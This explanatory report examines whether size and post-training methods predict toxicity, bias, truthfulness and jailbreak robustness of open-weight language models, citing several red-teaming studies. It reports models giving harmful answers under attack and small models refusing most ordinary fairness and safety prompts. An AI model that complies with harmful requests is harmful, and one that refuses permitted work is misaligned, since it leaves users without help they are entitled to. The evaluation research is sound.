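# Do model size and alignment method predict the trustworthiness of open-weight language models?

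## What do size, alignment method and trustworthiness mean here, and how are they measured?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A model published this way is open-weight, which is a weaker standard than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none of them supplies the data recipe that the definition requires.

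Someone choosing an open-weight language model has little to go on. They usually know its parameter count and whether the developer "aligned" it, meaning trained it further to be helpful and safe, with a method such as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Whether those two facts predict how toxic, biased, truthful or robust the model will be is an empirical question, but answering it requires defining the terms first, and most of them are harder to define than they seem.

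### From raw text to a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts each next token well. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since web pages contain both.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat version that follows requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) described the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to some 13,000 prompts, then trained the GPT-3 base model to imitate those answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network,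 the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted it to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Recent pipelines have more stages. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with its data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then an extension to long documents. SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning follow. The models trained from one base model include Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct, which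 answers directly, and RL-Zero, which skips SFT and preference training. Training the 32B Think model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 processors, and only about nine of those days went to post-training. File names usually identify the version. For example, Olmo-3-1125-32B is a base model and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct is a chat model.

The distinction between base and chat models has become less clear, though. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, so their base model has already been trained on text written as requests and answers. Some developers also release only the post-trained model, as with Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, so outsiders cannot measure what post-training changed.

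### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so one number is enough to describe its size. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects only a few of them for each token. According to Mistral AI, the router in Mistral Small 4 selects 4 of 128 experts.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones for the company's largest model, which therefore uses about 5% of its parameters on any given token. The total determines how much memory a machine needs to hold the model, and the active count determines roughly how much computation each token requires. Nobody has a principled way to choose between the two counts when studying trustworthiness. On a chart of toxicity against size, the same model could sit beside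 mid-sized dense models by active count or at the far right edge by total count, and the choice might change the slope of the trend line.

Model sizes can be hard to compare even within one developer's range. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 41 billion active parameters and 675 billion in total. The largest model is about 3 times the size of the 14B model by active parameters and about 48 times by total parameters, and it also has a different architecture.

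A model's parameter count also does not determine its behavior. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. The model's size did not change. The figures are Mistral's own, and they measure coding ability, not trustworthiness.

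### What each training method rewards

Four formulas cover most of what developers mean by an alignment method. None of them contains a term for toxicity, bias, truth or robustness, so these properties affect training only through the examples and judgements that people supply.

SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

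Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an example answer and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y$ given $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. The minus sign makes a low loss correspond to a high probability. SFT therefore rewards the model equally for imitating true and false example answers.

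The reward model learns from pairs of answers, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now holds comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer a labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other answer. The reward model $r_\phi$, with its own parameters $\phi$, gives each answer a single score. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first answer is preferred. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula is used to train the reward model to score $y_w$ above $y_l$, whatever the labeller's reasons were. Labellers' choices are noisy. In one check by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose data they were trained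 on, and two labellers agreed with each other about as often.

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, then adjusts the language model in small steps to maximise

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts, and the model writes the answers $y$ itself. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model produced by SFT. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero if they have not moved. $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. PPO trains the model to maximize the reward model's score minus this penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only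 on text resembling its training data, and without it the language model can find odd answers that score well for no good reason. Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding a term that keeps ordinary web text probable, to limit the drop in performance on standard language tasks.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the objective that PPO maximises: its best solution is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. Put that expression into the reward-model loss and the awkward rescaling factor, which is the same for both answers to a prompt, cancels. What remains is

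$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(x,y_w)-g_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $g_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the amount by which training has raised (or, if negative, lowered) the log-probability of an answer, and every other symbol is as before. DPO rewards a widening gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, measured from where the reference model stood. Only the gap counts. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and quarters that of the rejected one, the loss falls exactly as it would had the first doubled and the second stayed put.

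PPO and DPO therefore optimize the same objective, and in theory they would produce the same model from the same comparisons. In practice the models can differ, because PPO learns from scores on new answers the model generates during training, while standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs.

The labels on released models are less precise than the formulas. Olmo 3 went through "RL", but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that this stage used verifiable rewards, where a program can check an answer, and no KL penalty. Some of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct came from a GPT model acting as judge. The label "SFT, DPO, RL" on a model's page therefore doesn't establish that people scored its answers, and for much of Olmo 3's training they did not.

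### Four properties, four scores

Trustworthiness has no single scale. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test suite, divides it into eight perspectives, including privacy and machine ethics. A survey by Yang Liu and co-authors, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), uses seven categories and 29 subcategories. The survey puts toxicity, social bias, truthfulness and robustness in four different categories, so there is no reason in advance to expect them to improve or worsen together.

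**Toxicity** is rude, disrespectful or otherwise offensive language. Researchers rarely judge it by hand. They send the text to a classifier, most often Perspective API, which returns a score between 0 and 1, and Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read that score as the probability that the text is toxic. Their test consists of 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web, which a model has to continue. Since the same beginning can lead to a harmless continuation on one try and a vile one on the next, they drew 25 continuations for each and kept the worst. The average of these worst scores is the expected maximum toxicity:

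$$\text{EMT}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\max_{1\le i\le K}\; t(c_{p,i})$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts and $|\mathcal{P}|$ their number, $c_{p,i}$ is the $i$-th of $K$ continuations of prompt $p$, and $t$ is the classifier's score. With three prompts and four continuations each, invented scores might look like this:

| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
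| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.07 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.50. The plain average of all twelve scores is only 0.21, because most continuations are mild. If the tester had stopped after two continuations per prompt, the highest scores would have been 0.10, 0.04 and 0.20, and the same model would have scored 0.11. Extra continuations can raise the maximum but never lower it, so results from studies with different $K$ are not comparable. Gehman and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use 25, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses 10, and *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses 5. Many papers also report the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher, or two out of three in the example.

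**Social bias** here means how readily a model endorses stereotypes about groups of people. Wang and colleagues combined 24 demographic groups with 16 stereotype topics and worded each combination three ways, for a total of 1,152 statements. The tester asks the model whether it agrees with each statement. The score is the fraction it agrees with, so a model that agrees with 288 statements scores 0.25. A neutral answer counts the same as a firm "no". Other bias tests measure different things, such as which of two sentences is more probable under the model.

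**Truthfulness** is how well a model's statements match the facts. The standard test is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 categories. Li and colleagues used a multiple-choice form in which the model picks one of four or five options. The score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, and random guessing would score between 20% and 25%. Of the four scores, this is the only one where higher is better.

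Truthfulness differs from honesty. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that measuring honesty would require comparing what a model states with what it "believes", and they saw no way to determine the belief. Researchers have since made some progress. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of open-weight models as they processed true and false statements, some of them negated. The classifiers distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models gave answers that did not use this information. Missing knowledge and unused knowledge call for different remedies, but accuracy on a question set measures only the answers, so a low score may reflect either problem.

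**Robustness** is how little a model's behaviour worsens when its input is altered, unfamiliar or hostile. Wang and colleagues tested altered input with sentences in which an algorithm had changed words to cause errors, and unfamiliar input with examples such as questions in Shakespearean style. Hostile input includes prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training. The usual measure for hostile prompts is the attack success rate (ASR), the share that draw an unwanted response. For example, 30 successes in 200 attempts give an ASR of 15%. In work on altered text, ASR usually means the share of correct answers that the alteration turns into wrong ones. An ASR applies only to the set of attacks tested, and a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have an ASR of zero.

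### What "predict" can mean

In its weakest sense, "size predicts toxicity" means that size and toxicity scores are correlated across many models from many developers. If larger models have lower toxicity scores, this correlation can help someone choose a model without knowing why larger ones score better, as long as the pattern holds for new models. But large models also tend to come from richer companies, which may filter their data more carefully and spend more on post-training. Either practice could produce the correlation even if size had no effect, and size would then be a poor guide to the toxicity of a large model released without that safety work. Comparisons of "aligned" and "unaligned" models collected from different sources have the same problem.

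Comparing sizes within one model family avoids much of this problem. Li and colleagues chose the Pythia models, at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, because their design and training procedure stay constant across sizes. If a score rises or falls steadily from the smallest model to the largest, size is the most obvious explanation. A trend across only three sizes is still weak evidence, because three unrelated scores would form one by chance a third of the time. Training can also differ within a family. The two sizes of Olmo 3 had long-document training stages of different lengths (50 billion and 100 billion tokens), and Ettinger and colleagues list separate post-training datasets for the 7B and 32B Think models.

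The effect of an alignment method can be measured with a matched comparison, which tests the same model before and after a single training stage. Ouyang and colleagues could make one because InstructGPT and GPT-3 had the same architecture and differed only in the fine-tuning on human data. Their labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the much larger 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Li and colleagues applied PPO and DPO separately to the same SFT model, so that each result could be compared with that model.

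These two designs come close to isolating a cause because they hold most other things fixed. But a training stage combines a method with a dataset, and a before-and-after comparison measures their joint effect, so a measured effect of DPO is specific to the preference pairs used. It can also be easy to mistake which published checkpoint a model was trained from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* notes that the SFT stage of Olmo 3's Instruct branch starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Comparing Olmo 3 Base with Instruct-SFT therefore measures the effect of two rounds of fine-tuning, the first on about 2.3 million reasoning traces.

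Separating the effect of the alignment method from that of the data requires training a model twice and changing only one of them. Laubrock did this on a small scale, keeping the parameter count and method the same and adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI-written news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model trained with the added examples was better at distinguishing human from AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but it rated human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones.

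## Do broad comparisons find that larger open-weight models are more trustworthy?

To separate the effects of size and post-training, researchers need a model family with a base and a chat version at each of several sizes. Few developers release such a family, and the best-known example is from 2023.

### One family at several sizes

The grid comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and covers two of the four properties. *Llama 2* measures truthfulness with TruthfulQA, but has each model write its own answers instead of picking from a list. The score is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative, so evasive answers don't raise it. For toxicity, the paper uses ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about different social groups, and reports the percentage of outputs that an automatic metric marked as toxic.

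| | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers, base (%) | 33.29 | 41.86 | 43.45 | 50.18 |
| True and informative answers, chat (%) | 57.04 | 62.18 | 67.20 | 64.14 |
| Toxic outputs, base (%) | 21.25 | 26.10 | 21.19 | 24.60 |
| Toxic outputs, chat (%) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Truthfulness improves with both model size and post-training. Going from 7B to 70B adds 17 points to the base model's score, while post-training adds between 14 and 24 points at a fixed size. The smallest chat model scores 57%, compared with 50% for the largest base model. But post-training helps the 70B model least, and the 34B chat model scores higher than the 70B chat model.

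Toxicity, by contrast, has no clear trend with size among the base models, where the 13B model is the most toxic and the 34B model the least. Post-training reduces it to almost zero at every size (bottom row). This test is too easy for the four chat models, so we can't tell from their scores whether size affects toxicity in a chat model.

The same report has base-model scores for three other families, and they follow a similar pattern. Truthfulness rises with size in all three, from 27% to 49% in Llama 1 (7B to 65B), from 26% to 40% in Falcon (7B to 40B) and from 29% to 35% in MPT (7B to 30B). Toxicity barely changes in Llama 1 and MPT but rises from 15% to 23% in Falcon. Meta's researchers suggested that their own 13B and 70B base models might be more toxic because of the larger amount or different mix of pretraining data. If so, parameter count did not cause that increase.

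The effect of post-training also depends heavily on what goes into it. Llama 2-Chat's training included example answers to hostile prompts and a separate reward model for safety. The instruction-tuned Falcon 7B improved much less over its base model. Its toxicity fell from 15% to 8%, and its truthfulness rose by 2 points. For MPT 7B, toxicity fell from 22% to 16% and truthfulness rose by 1 point. Toxicity fell in all three families at the 7B size, but the drop ranged from 6 to 21 points, so knowing only that a model had been through post-training would have predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

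*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a more recent grid for a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The grid's second axis is the version, 1.0 or 1.5, so the difference between versions combines the effects of everything the developers changed between releases. BBQ is a question-answering test of social bias, and HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. Higher ToxiGen scores are better here, the reverse of Meta's scale.

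| | Better if | 8B, v1.0 | 70B, v1.0 | 8B, v1.5 | 70B, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | higher | 65.2 | 68.6 | 67.6 | 80.5 |
| ToxiGen | higher | 70.4 | 62.5 | 81.8 | 86.8 |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | lower | 4.7 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| HarmBench (ASR) | lower | 35.2 | 31.9 | 26.5 | 29.1 |

The 70B model does better than the 8B on BBQ and PolygloToxicityPrompts in both versions. In version 1.0 it was worse on ToxiGen and better on HarmBench, but in version 1.5 both results reversed. Some of these gaps are only about 3 points and could be noise, but the change on ToxiGen, from 8 points behind to 5 points ahead, is less likely to be. Within this family, then, the larger model was not consistently less toxic. Version 1.5 also scores worse than version 1.0 on PolygloToxicityPrompts at both sizes, although *Apertus 1.5* describes the toxicity of its outputs as low throughout.

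Outside researchers who attempt a larger comparison lack some of the models they need. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) collects 23 open-weight models of 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and tries to pair base models with instruction-tuned ones. Qwen3 has both versions at 0.6B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 235B but not at 32B, and the collection has no base versions of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

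### Three studies, three answers

Because so few complete grids exist, researchers mostly compare many models from many developers. Three such studies seem to contradict each other. Larger models do worse in the first study and better in the second, and size has no consistent effect in the third.

The earliest is by Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?* They used hostile prompts to test five families, Vicuna, MPT, Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2, at sizes from 7B to 70B. The prompts covered eight aspects of trustworthiness, among them toxicity, stereotypes, hallucination and robustness, and the main result is the attack success rate averaged over all eight. In each of the four families with more than one size, the average rose as the base model grew. Llama 2 had the highest average of the five families, even though Mo and colleagues considered it arguably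 the strongest at ordinary language tasks. General ability was therefore no guide to trustworthiness in their sample. (Vicuna was a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama, so "base" is a loose description of that family.)

Three of the eight aspects had almost no room to get worse with size, so nearly all of the upward trend in the average must come from the other five. Across all 19 models in the study, base and chat together, the attacks succeeded 99.9% of the time on stereotypes, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Results were nearly as extreme for privacy and for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim. On hallucination, one of the other five aspects, the average was 51% with a standard deviation of 36 points. The study is evidence that larger base models were easier to mislead in 2023, but it provides almost no evidence on whether size affects social bias.

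Mo and colleagues did not establish why larger base models did worse. A plausible explanation is that larger base models are better at continuing the pattern in a prompt, and the patterns in these prompts were harmful. The effect of post-training fits that explanation. The average attack success rate was lower in the chat versions of Llama 2 and MPT than in their base versions, but higher in the instruction-tuned versions of Falcon and Mistral. Mo and colleagues attributed the difference to the focus of the fine-tuning. The Llama 2 and MPT chat models had safety training or preference data about harmlessness, while the Falcon and Mistral models were trained to follow instructions, which can include harmful ones.

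Meta's researchers found that the instruction-tuned version of Falcon 7B was about half as toxic as the base model on ToxiGen, but the same kind of tuning was associated with less resistance to manipulation on another test. Mo and colleagues suggested combining a moderately sized model with safety training rather than only scaling up, and the Llama 2 grid supports that advice for truthfulness and toxicity.

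Çetin, Özen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEthics*, came to the opposite conclusion about size. They tested 29 instruction-tuned models of 1 to 72 billion parameters with 1,790 prompts in English and the same number in Turkish. The safety set has 174 prompts, mostly requests for harmful help. The fairness set has 149 prompts on bias and offensive content. The reliability set has 135 questions about facts and logic, some from TruthfulQA. For robustness, the team put 37 of these prompts into 36 hostile wordings each, which makes up the remaining 1,332. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer was acceptable.

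The main finding is that larger models mostly behave better. Among models without reasoning training, those with at least 10 billion parameters averaged 82.2% overall in English, and smaller ones averaged 76.9%. The overall score is the unweighted average of six scores: safety, fairness and reliability, each with and without the hostile wordings. About 70% of the 5-point gap comes from the two reliability scores, so in English the larger models rated as more ethical mostly because they got more facts right. On the reliability questions without hostile wordings, the larger models averaged 55.7% and the smaller ones 43.7%. On the safety prompts without hostile wordings, the averages were 96.9% and 96.3%, a difference of roughly one prompt in 174.

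The gap is much wider in Turkish and appears on every measure. Larger models averaged 90.7% on safety and smaller ones 72.7%, and the gaps in fairness and reliability were about 22 points each. Çetin and colleagues describe ethical evaluation as independent of language because the overall pattern was similar in both languages. That claim is hard to accept for the effect of size, since the safety gap in Turkish is 30 times the gap in English. Small models have less capacity for languages that are rare in their training data, which may weaken both their understanding of requests and the effect of their safety training.

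Scores for every model in the study make it possible to follow one family through six sizes. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, English | 34.9 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 58.6 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| Safety, English | 98.9 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| Safety, English, hostile wordings | 80.6 | 89.4 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 93.8 | 96.3 |
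| Safety, Turkish | 58.4 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| Refusals of English safety prompts | 89.7 | 81.5 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 64.1 |

Reliability rises with each increase in model size, while plain English safety is flat. A safety score gives full marks to both refusals and harmless answers, and the last row suggests that the flat result combines the two. The 1.5B model refused 90% of the safety prompts and the 72B model 64%, so the larger model more often gave a harmless answer that engaged with the question. The small model also refused 46% of the fairness prompts, against 14% for the largest. Meta's human raters noticed something similar in Falcon, whose one- or two-sentence replies rarely broke the safety guidelines but were not much help.

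In the third study, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They drew harmful requests from five existing datasets, two of which include ready-made jailbreaks, and ran every model with and without four additional attacks. A safety classifier judged each response nine times, and the majority verdict was used. If a model wrote out its reasoning, the response counted as unsafe when either the reasoning or the answer contained harmful content.

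Their ranking uses worst-case scores. For each dataset they took the highest attack success rate that any attack setting achieved against the model, then averaged the five results:

$$S(m)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_m}\;\text{ASR}(m,d,a)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $d$ a dataset and $\mathcal{A}_m$ the set of attack settings used on that model, including no extra attack. A lower score means a safer model. Taking the maximum over attack settings makes a large difference. The attack success rate for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, a ByteDance model, rose from 0.6% to 96.5% under the strongest attack, and the ranking uses the second figure. Models that can switch their reasoning on and off faced the attacks in both modes, so they had more chances of a bad result.

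By this measure, the safest model was GPT-OSS-20B, followed by Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The safest families were GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The most vulnerable were Seed-OSS, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and an older generation of Mistral. The Huawei team found no general correlation between size and safety. Gemma became safer with size, while GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and the distilled DeepSeek models became less safe. The team concluded that reasoning ability and training matter more than scale or architecture.

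The trends within families are weaker evidence than that list suggests. The Gemma and GPT-OSS trends each rest on two models. Even if size had no effect, the larger of two models would come out worse about half the time. A comparison within Qwen3-Next is more convincing. Its Instruct and Thinking versions have the same base model and the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the significant disparity in safety that the Huawei team found between them.

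Their figures for two Qwen3 models show that the effect of size can reverse when the models reason before answering. On one dataset, without the four extra attacks, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 8.8% at 8B to 7.0% at 32B when the models answered directly. With the same weights and requests, it rose from 15.6% to 21.9% when the models wrote out their reasoning first. Part of the increase may come from the classifier, which the team found slightly too likely to flag reasoning that discusses harm before a refusal.

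Architecture predicts safety no better than size does. The three safest models are all mixtures of experts, but dense Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models of 12 to 27 billion parameters are safer than several larger mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B. The Huawei team drew no conclusion about architecture because the developers' safety data and training methods are not comparable. The second-safest model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, is one of the larger models in the study by total parameters (80 billion) but among the very smallest by active parameters (about 3 billion).

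### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of model. Mo and colleagues found their upward trend in models that mostly had no safety training, whereas the two later studies tested models after post-training. A tendency of larger base models to go along with harmful prompts may disappear when they are trained to refuse. Training that rewards only obedience can have the opposite effect, as it did with Falcon and Mistral.

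That does not explain why Çetin and colleagues and the Huawei team got different results, since both tested post-trained models. Their results differ mainly because their scores cover different things. Factual accuracy makes up a third of the overall score in *OpenEthics* but is not part of the Huawei ranking. Without the reliability questions and the Turkish prompts, *OpenEthics* is left with a safety score that hardly changes with size, which is close to what the Huawei team reported.

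The strength of the attacks explains much of the rest. The hostile wordings in *OpenEthics* were fairly mild, lowering average English safety across all 29 models only from 94.3% to 91.5%. The drop was larger for smaller models. Among models without reasoning training, those under 10 billion parameters lost 6 points and larger ones lost 2. But the single most effective wording lowered the average for all models to 52.9%, and the Huawei ranking records such worst cases. Its strongest attack multiplied the average success rate by 3.4 for models answering without reasoning. Larger post-trained models may well resist ordinary manipulation better than smaller ones and still be no safer against the best available attack. Neither study tested this directly by running mild and severe attacks on many model sizes from one family and reporting both trends.

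Model families also differ by more than sizes within a family do. In *OpenEthics*, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 99.5% on plain English safety prompts, while a distilled model of the same size, 14B, scored 69.0%. The study's largest gap between sizes of one family on those prompts was 9.5 points, between the distilled 14B model and the 32B version (78.5%). In Llama 3.2, the score fell with size, from 91.3% at 1B to 83.9% at 3B. Family rankings also need some caution. Both recent studies place Gemma near the top, for example, but other tests do not.

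### How a pooled trend can mislead

When families differ this much, a correlation calculated over all models can have the opposite sign from the trend inside every family. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Suppose there are only four models, with these invented results:

| Family | Size | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7B | 40% |
| A | 14B | 45% |
| B | 30B | 10% |
| B | 70B | 15% |

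In each family the larger model gives more harmful answers. The pooled correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the size of model $i$ in billions of parameters, $y_i$ is its percentage of harmful answers, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all four models, 30.25 and 27.5. The top of the fraction comes to −1,067.5. The two sums under the root are 2,384.75 and 925, so

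$$r=\frac{-1067.5}{\sqrt{2384.75\times 925}}\approx -0.72$$

This is a strong negative correlation, so larger models appear considerably safer. It would be even stronger, at about −0.81, with the logarithm of size, which is common in charts of this kind.

The correlation is negative because the difference between the families outweighs the trend within them. The top of the fraction is the sum of two parts. The first compares each model with its own family's average and comes to +117.5, with 17.5 from family A and 100 from family B. The second compares the family averages with each other. Family A averages 10.5 billion parameters and 42.5% harmful answers, and family B averages 50 billion and 12.5%, which gives −1,185. The two parts add up to −1,067.5. If we subtract each family's average from both size and score, which leaves only the first part, the correlation is about +0.82.

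Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different choices. Preferring larger models helps someone choosing among all four without knowing their families, because the larger ones come from the more careful developer. Within family B, however, following the same rule means picking the 70B model over the 30B and getting 15% harmful answers instead of 10%. The rule would also fail if developer A released a 100B model without changing its methods.

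*OpenEthics* shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Larger models score a fraction of a point higher on average on plain English safety, but the score falls with size within Gemma 2 (99.4% at 9B, 98.7% at 27B), OLMo 2 (99.5% at 7B, 98.7% at 13B) and Llama 3.2. Except in Llama 3.2, these differences are too small to matter in practice, and they mainly show that a pooled average is not evidence about any one family.

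Model size can be correlated with factors other than the developer's care, such as release date. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 72 models by size, release date and whether they are open-weight or proprietary. The median violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 proprietary ones. The clearest exception among the proprietary models was an old one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3%. If the larger models in a sample also tend to be newer, progress in safety training over time will look like an effect of size.

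Release date is also an imperfect guide. In the Huawei ranking, a 14B Mistral model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than an older 7B one. But three models from the second half of 2025, openPangu-Embedded-7B-v1.1, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct and GLM-4.5-Air, were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which came out in July 2024. Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct and GLM-4.5-Air are also several times the size of the Llama model.

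## Do larger or aligned models produce less toxic and less biased text?

A broad safety score can rise while one of its parts gets worse. Narrower scores can have the same problem. Çetin and colleagues' fairness set combines 99 prompts about bias with 50 about hate speech, harassment and other sensitive content, so a model could do well on one kind of prompt and badly on the other. Seeing how size and post-training affect toxicity and bias requires separate tests for each.

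### Toxicity

Pretraining rewards a base model for predicting how real text continues, and on the web an insult often follows an insult. Larger base models predict text better, so they should match the tone of a toxic prompt more closely and give more toxic continuations. The same ability should make them less toxic after a mild prompt, because a small model drifts off the subject more often and can land on something unpleasant. How the two effects add up depends on the mix of prompts, as these invented figures show:

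| | Toxic continuations after toxic prompts | Toxic continuations after mild prompts | Overall, if 20% of prompts are toxic | Overall, if 50% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| Large model | 60% | 5% | 16% | 32.5% |

The large model follows the tone of its prompt much more closely than the small model does, but a test in which one in five prompts is toxic would show no effect of size.

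Published trends neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out. Of the four base-model families in Meta's report, only Falcon became clearly more toxic with size. But Meta's percentages pool all the prompts, while the explanation predicts that the gap between responses to toxic and mild prompts widens as models grow. Testing it would require separate results for the two kinds of prompt at several sizes of one base model.

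In the more recent Apertus family, size mattered less than whatever the developers changed between versions. On both toxicity tests, each model's score changed more between versions 1.0 and 1.5 than the 8B and 70B scores differed within either version.

Models of the same size can also differ widely in toxicity. *TRUSTGPT* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight language models with prompts meant to draw out toxic text. Five had 13 billion parameters, but the distributions of their toxicity scores differed greatly. FastChat was the most toxic of the eight, with a considerable portion of its text scoring above 0.6 on Perspective API's scale, followed by ChatGPT and Vicuna.

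ChatGPT ranks near the top despite its extensive RLHF, probably because Huang and colleagues removed refusals before they calculated the scores. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests and answers the other five with text that scores 0.8, its average by this method is 0.8. But on older prompt sets, only 0.5% of ChatGPT's outputs scored above 0.5. Alignment can make toxic text much rarer without making it milder, and a single average may reflect either frequency or severity.

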